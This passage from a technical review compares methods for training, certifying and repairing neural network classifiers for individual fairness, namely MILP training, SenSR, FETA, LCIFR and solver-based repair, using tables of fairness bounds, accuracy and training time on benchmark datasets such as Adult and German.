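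In Zhang and Sun's experiments on six datasets, changing the sensitive attribute never altered the trained network's prediction for anyone in the test data. After ordinary training on the Law School dataset, this was true for only 25.6% of people. But Zhang and Sun verified only the initial networks, so these test results do not certify the trained networks. Verifying a trained network can be much harder. On an ordinary network for the Adult dataset, Fairify spent 178 minutes on 21 of 16,000 partitions, found counterexamples in 15 and left 6 undecided.

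A developer who wants attribute-flip fairness can obtain an exact certificate more simply by setting every weight attached to the sensitive attribute to zero after training, so that flipping the attribute cannot change the output. If randomisation has already trained the network to ignore the attribute, this should barely affect accuracy.

### Repairing a trained network

The repair method that Ma and colleagues published in 2026 uses gradient descent to narrow the ranges of the hidden neurons, then uses a MILP to adjust the final layer. This produces a valid proof for people similar to someone in the repair set.

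The MILP has to avoid multiplying unknown weights by unknown neuron outputs, so Ma and colleagues use linear programming duality. The lowest score over a region with linear boundaries equals the highest value of a second linear program, which multiplies new unknowns by the fixed positions of the boundaries. The network's weights enter this second program only through linear equations, so they no longer multiply any unknowns. Any permitted values of the new unknowns give a valid lower bound on the score, and an upper bound works the same way.

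In their two-neuron example, the final score is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and each neuron's output h can reach 14. Plain intervals treat the neurons separately, which gives a lowest score of −1.8. If both weights change equally, the repair must shrink each from 0.1 to 0.036 to keep the score from falling below zero. The linear bounds limit h₁ + h₂ to 19.6, so shrinking each weight to 0.051 is enough. The real maximum of the sum is 16, which would allow weights of 0.0625. The repair with linear bounds therefore changes the network less than the repair with plain intervals, but still more than fairness requires.

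In the experiments, the repair set was 100 people drawn at random from the training data. Repair reduced the number of them treated unfairly from about nine on average to zero. Repairs took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 points. Across the full datasets, the share of people with a counterexample fell from 10.56% to 0.43%. The corresponding figure for the input space is an estimate, not a proof, because it comes from 100,000 random samples.

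For race on the Adult dataset, the share fell only from 4.15% to 1.48%. On the German dataset it fell to zero, but both repaired networks were 69.67% accurate, about as accurate as approving everyone would be.

The number of binary variables depends on the size of the repair set, not the size of the network, so the MILP can stay small even for a large model. The MILP grows when fairness must be proved around more people, and covering Adult's whole training set would take 38,438 binary variables.

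## Measured comparisons of fairness, accuracy and time

Few researchers have trained classifiers on the same data both with a solver and with gradient methods alone. Benussi et al., Zhang and Sun, and Mohammadi et al. compared training methods, while Ma et al. compared ways of repairing a trained network. Each team measured fairness differently, and a method tends to do best on the measure that its training targets.

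### Score gaps between similar people

Benussi and colleagues trained blind networks, SenSR networks, and networks that used a MILP solver during training to find the worst-treated similar person. They certified all the networks at ε = 0.2 under SenSR's metric. Each cell gives the average certified bound δ\*, accuracy and balanced accuracy, in that order.

| Dataset | Blind | SenSR | MILP training |
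|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.848, 83.1%, 71.8% | 0.063, 69.4%, 74.3% | 0.006, 71.5%, 76.1% |
| Credit | 0.230, 81.7%, 64.8% | 0.024, 74.3%, 68.7% | 0.008, 77.9%, 69.9% |
| German | 0.090, 75.1%, 62.3% | 0.107, 70.5%, 71.9% | 0.002, 68.5%, 71.9% |

MILP training reduced δ\* by a factor of about 10 compared with SenSR on Adult, 3 on Credit and 54 on German. In a separate run on Adult, with one hidden layer of 100 units, δ\* was 0.00072 after nine hours of MILP training and 58 times as large, at 0.042, after SenSR.

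Benussi and colleagues also report that, for networks with more than one hidden layer, MILP training outperformed SenSR by a factor of 27,739 on average. An average of ratios can be very large when just one denominator is close to zero. For example, if SenSR reaches 0.05 on two networks, while MILP training reaches 0.01 on one and 0.000001 on the other, the ratios are 5 and 50,000, and their average is about 25,000.

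The real ratio for at least one network must be 27,739 or more. If SenSR's bound for that network was 0.1, the bound after MILP training was below 0.000004, which is smaller than the solver's precision of 0.00001. Differences between gaps this small don't matter to a lender. Such values may also not be valid bounds, because the paper's definition of δ\* can understate the largest gap.

A low δ\* can also come from scores that hardly vary. If all of a network's scores lie between 0.49 and 0.51, δ\* cannot exceed 0.02, yet two similar people can still fall on opposite sides of a cut-off at 0.5. The published tables give δ\* without the range of the scores, so readers cannot rule this out. For the 100-unit network, moving age from 0 to 1 in five steps of 0.2 would change the score by at most 0.0036. Either the network relies almost entirely on categorical features, or its scores are so close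 together that tiny differences decide the class.

On Adult, the MILP-trained networks are less accurate than a rule that predicts a low income for everyone, which would be right 76% of the time, but their balanced accuracy is the highest of the three. Since 24% of people in the data have high incomes, the two accuracy figures imply that these networks correctly classify about 85% of high earners and 67% of everyone else, compared with about 50% and 94% for the blind networks. The MILP-trained networks therefore predict a high income for about 45% of people, and part of the difference in accuracy comes from how often each network does so. Comparing the networks at equal rates of positive predictions would show more clearly how much accuracy is lost by training for fairness.

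Results also vary with the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights. Benussi and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden units five times on each dataset. The table gives the standard deviation of δ\*.

| Training | Adult | Credit | German | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| SenSR | 0.017 | 0.22 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| MILP | 0.0056 | 0.12 | 0.0022 | 0.00055 |

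They conclude that their method gives the most consistent results, but on Credit its results varied three times as much as those of blind training. The five MILP-trained networks there had δ\* values with a standard deviation of 0.12. Since δ\* cannot be negative, at least one of them must have been above 0.2, close to the blind networks' average of 0.230. A developer who trained only once could get that network.

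The evidence still favours MILP training on this measure. Its average δ\* is the lowest on all three datasets in the first table, and its balanced accuracy is at least as high as SenSR's. But the improvement on typical networks is 3- to 60-fold, and the solver trained the networks for the same quantity, metric and ε later used to certify them.

### Decisions when only the sensitive attribute changes

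Zhang and Sun tested MILP training on attribute-flip fairness, using networks with five hidden layers. For each person in the test data, they checked whether changing the sensitive attribute altered the decision. They compared MILP training with ordinary training, LCIFR, their own method of randomising the sensitive attribute, and U-DIF, which is the certified penalty of Wicker and colleagues with γ above zero. Each cell gives the share of people whose decision stayed the same, then accuracy.

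| Dataset (attribute) | Ordinary | LCIFR | MILP | U-DIF | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (age) | 96.80%, 83.30% | 100%, 83.10% | 92.83%, 76.20% | 100%, 82.12% | 100%, 83.23% |
| Adult (race) | 96.64%, 83.30% | 100%, 83.22% | 99.22%, 78.18% | 100%, 83.15% | 100%, 83.24% |
| Adult (sex) | 96.36%, 83.30% | 100%, 83.10% | 94.68%, 83.10% | 99.72%, 83.17% | 100%, 83.23% |
| Bank (age) | 84.19%, 89.00% | 99.94%, 88.50% | 96.93%, 88.04% | 100%, 87.93% | 100%, 88.51% |
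| German (age) | 88.50%, 75.50% | 100%, 74.50% | 83.50%, 75.00% | 100%, 70.50% | 100%, 75.50% |
| German (sex) | 87.00%, 75.50% | 100%, 75.00% | 90.00%, 75.00% | 100%, 70.49% | 100%, 75.00% |
| Compas (race) | 90.11%, 72.53% | 100%, 66.37% | 95.71%, 55.95% | 100%, 55.37% | 100%, 67.75% |
| Health (sex) | 64.10%, 80.70% | 99.10%, 80.90% | 96.61%, 70.07% | 100%, 68.93% | 100%, 80.70% |
| Law School (sex) | 25.60%, 84.41% | 51.10%, 84.40% | 98.62%, 75.74% | 90.36%, 83.96% | 100%, 84.40% |

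On Adult, MILP training scored between 92.8% and 99.2% for fairness, below LCIFR, U-DIF and the randomised method. Its accuracy was also five to seven points lower for age and race. It was less fair than ordinary training on Adult with age, Adult with sex, and German with age.

Benussi and colleagues' method limits the gap between scores, while the attribute-flip test counts changes of class. Scores of 0.501 and 0.499 would satisfy a very strict limit on the gap but count as unfair in the test. The test also doesn't measure protection for similar people whose other features differ, which is the main purpose of a learned metric. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that the guarantees are "fundamentally different". Their result shows that MILP training is a poor choice for attribute-flip fairness, but not that it fails to limit score gaps between similar people.

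Law School is the exception, because MILP training beat both LCIFR and U-DIF on fairness there, but it was more than eight points less accurate than either. Zhang and Sun's starting network was already 73.7% accurate on that dataset, only two points below the MILP-trained network. On Compas the starting network scored 55.6%, and neither MILP training at 55.95% nor U-DIF at 55.37% improved much on it. None of the methods beat the starting network's 75.55% on German. High fairness scores in these cases may partly reflect networks that give most people the same answer.

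### The accuracy of blind models

Blind models satisfy attribute-flip fairness automatically, so a solver-based method for that condition should at least be more accurate than they are. Mohammadi and colleagues report that their method, FETA, is more accurate. FETA retrains a network on counterexamples and then takes a majority vote. They compared it with a blind network and with their own run of LCIFR. The table gives accuracy, then the share of people in the test data with a counterexample.

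| Dataset | Blind | LCIFR | FETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 70.30%, 0% | 72.30%, 0.20% | 75.30%, 0% |
| IPUMS Adult | 78.90%, 0% | 81.52%, 0.05% | 79.46%, 0% |
| Law School | 74.19%, 0% | 74.13%, 0.008% | 84.14%, 0% |

FETA appears to outperform the blind network, by as much as ten points on Law School, because the two were trained unequally. FETA starts from a network already trained on the full training set, for up to 500 passes on German and IPUMS Adult and 100 on Law School. The blind network received only the 50 passes of the retraining stage, on the same small samples (1% of the training data on IPUMS Adult and 2% on Law School). On German it could use all the data, but after 50 passes it was about as accurate as a model that approves everyone.

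FETA's vote is in effect also a blind model, and it is 84.14% accurate on Law School, so blindness does not explain the low score there. A developer could probably train an ordinary blind network to imitate the vote by using its decisions as labels.

Other results suggest how accurate a fully trained blind network would be. On German, the blind networks of Benussi and colleagues reached 75.1%, almost the same as FETA. However, they withheld only sex and marital status, while Mohammadi and colleagues also treated age and foreign-worker status as sensitive. On IPUMS Adult, the blind network came within 0.6 points of FETA after seeing only about 350 people in each pass, and the original network, which used every attribute, reached 81.57%. A fully trained blind network would probably score between 78.9% and 81.6%, and could well beat FETA's 79.46%. The experiment therefore gives no good reason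 to use a solver instead of removing the sensitive attributes.

On IPUMS Adult, LCIFR was two percentage points more accurate than FETA and left almost no counterexamples. However, Mohammadi and colleagues let only categorical sensitive attributes vary for LCIFR, so its counterexample rates do not cover changes in age. FETA also covers age and guarantees a result for everyone, but its vote takes about ten seconds per person on this dataset.

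On Law School, the comparison between FETA and LCIFR depends heavily on LCIFR's settings. In the run by Mohammadi and colleagues, LCIFR was 74.13% accurate, barely better than the 72.98% from giving every student the same answer. They also quote the results that Ruoss and colleagues published for LCIFR, with an accuracy of 84.4% and counterexamples for 48.9% of people. The two runs used different sensitive attributes, and Mohammadi and colleagues fixed the weight on fairness at 1.0. Intermediate weights might have balanced accuracy and fairness better, so a single setting is weak evidence that FETA is ten points more accurate.

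### Repairing the same networks

Ma and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because every method started from the same trained networks and had to repair unfair treatment of the same 100 people. Among the competing methods, flipping fine-tunes a network on copies of people's records with the sensitive attributes changed. GRFT uses gradients to bring the outputs for unfairly treated pairs closer together. CARE searches for the neurons responsible for unfairness and adjusts them using particle swarm optimization, a heuristic search that does not use gradients. The figures are averages over nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute.

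| Method | Unfair cases among the 100 | Unfair cases in full dataset | Accuracy lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, gradient steps and MILP | 0% | 0.43% | 2.27 points | 18 s |
| GRFT | 2.78% | 3.02% | 3.32 points | about 1 s |
| Flipping | 3.56% | 4.13% | 1.81 points | about 1 s |
| CARE | 3.33% | 4.54% | 2.37 points | 244 s |

Eliminating every counterexample among the people in the repair set is well worth eighteen seconds. The lower rate of counterexamples in the full dataset is harder to attribute to the MILP, because the gradient steps before it already use bounds covering everyone similar to each person, while GRFT uses only sampled pairs. A gradient method with the same bounds might generalise equally well. GRFT did better in one case, race on Adult, where it left 0.64% of people with a counterexample, compared with 1.48% for the MILP-based method.

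The difference widened when two sensitive attributes could change together. The average share of people with a counterexample was 1.85% after the solver-based repair, 8.74% after flipping and 9.46% after GRFT.

Four tools that actively search for unfair pairs gave a harder test than random sampling. After the solver-based repair by Ma and colleagues, these tools found on average 5% to 16% as many counterexamples as before. After GRFT, they found 37% to 63% as many. Flipping sometimes increased the number of counterexamples. For sex on the German dataset, one tool found 5.79 times as many after the repair. The solver-based repair also left many counterexamples for race on the Adult dataset, where one tool still found 74% as many as in the original network.

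### Training time

Benussi and colleagues give the only direct timings of MILP and gradient training. The table covers networks with two hidden layers of 16 units.

| Dataset | Blind | SenSR | MILP training | MILP time relative to SenSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 22 s | 22 s | 353 min | about 960 times |
| Credit | 30 s | 9 s | 710 min | about 4,700 times |
| German | 6 s | 5 s | 19 min | about 230 times |
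| Crime | 6 s | 4 s | 20 min | 300 times |

Training on Credit took twice as long as on Adult, although Credit has fewer people and the networks trained for a quarter as many epochs. One likely reason is that Credit has 144 features after preprocessing and Adult has 40. With one hidden layer on Adult, an eightfold increase in units, from 8 to 64, only increased the time from 121 to 302 minutes, though 100 units took nine hours. Each mixed-integer program solved during training fixes one person, so these times are weak evidence of how global certification scales.

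Benussi and colleagues argue that a developer spends this training time only once and that sensitive applications may justify it. A lender that trains one model a year can spare six hours, but choosing settings requires many runs. Testing ten settings with five random seeds each on Adult would take about 12 days with MILP training and 18 minutes with SenSR.

SenSR also had far less computing time in the comparison. In 353 minutes, a developer could train about 100 SenSR networks from different starting points, spend three minutes certifying each one, and keep the fairest. SenSR's results vary a lot on Credit, so this might narrow the gap considerably there.

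On Adult, 400 epochs of SenSR reportedly took 22 seconds, the same as 35 epochs of blind training, even though SenSR does extra work at every step. A SenSR epoch may therefore be a single batch or a small sample instead of a full pass over the data. If so, SenSR training processed much less data than the same number of full passes would.

Zhang and Sun timed ordinary training, LCIFR and their own method, but not MILP training. On Adult, 100 epochs took about 122 seconds with their method and 497 with LCIFR, which agrees with their conclusion that their method is about four times faster. They also report speeds of 0.82 steps per second for LCIFR and 0.20 for their method, which would imply the opposite. They probably swapped the labels, because dividing 100 epochs by the two times gives 0.82 for their method and 0.20 for LCIFR.

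Wicker and colleagues compare their training times with MILP training times copied from Benussi and colleagues. They write that their own experiments ran on a laptop and the MILP experiments on a multi-GPU machine, but Benussi and colleagues list a single GPU. Wicker and colleagues trained networks of 4,096 neurons in under an hour, while MILP training took more than ten hours for 64 neurons on the Credit dataset. No plausible difference in hardware explains a gap that large. However, Wicker and colleagues did not include an MILP-trained network in their tests of accuracy and fairness, and their certificate bounds an average instead of the worst case.

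The last table lists the largest network that each team trained or repaired with each method. If a time is for a smaller network, the entry gives that network's size.

| Method | Guarantee | Largest model | Dataset size | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP training, Benussi and colleagues | None from training; a separate certificate bounds the gap for all similar pairs | 100 hidden units | 45,222 people (Adult) | 9 hours |
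| SenSR, run by Benussi and colleagues | None from training; the same certificate can follow | 100 hidden units | 45,222 people (Adult) | 22 seconds for 64 units |
| FETA, Mohammadi and colleagues | Same decision for any sensitive attributes, if ties follow a fixed rule | 48 hidden units | 86,000 people (Law School), with 2% sampled for retraining | Not reported |
| Certified training, Khedr and Shoukry | None from training; a verifier then certifies each partition | 60 hidden units | 1,000 people (German) | Not reported |
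| Certified penalties, Wicker and colleagues | Bound on an average score gap, if the similarity box is valid | 4,096 hidden units | US census data with millions of records | Under 5 minutes with γ = 0; under an hour with the lower-bound penalty |
| LCIFR, run by Zhang and Sun | Local certificates, computed after training | 124 hidden units | 32,561 people (Adult) | 497 seconds |
| Randomised attribute, Zhang and Sun | No valid proof for the trained network | 8.4 million parameters | 32,561 people (Adult) | 122 seconds for 124 hidden units |
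| Repair with a MILP, Ma and colleagues | Same class for everyone similar to a person in the repair set | Networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies | 48,842 people (Adult), with 100 in the repair set | 18 seconds on average |
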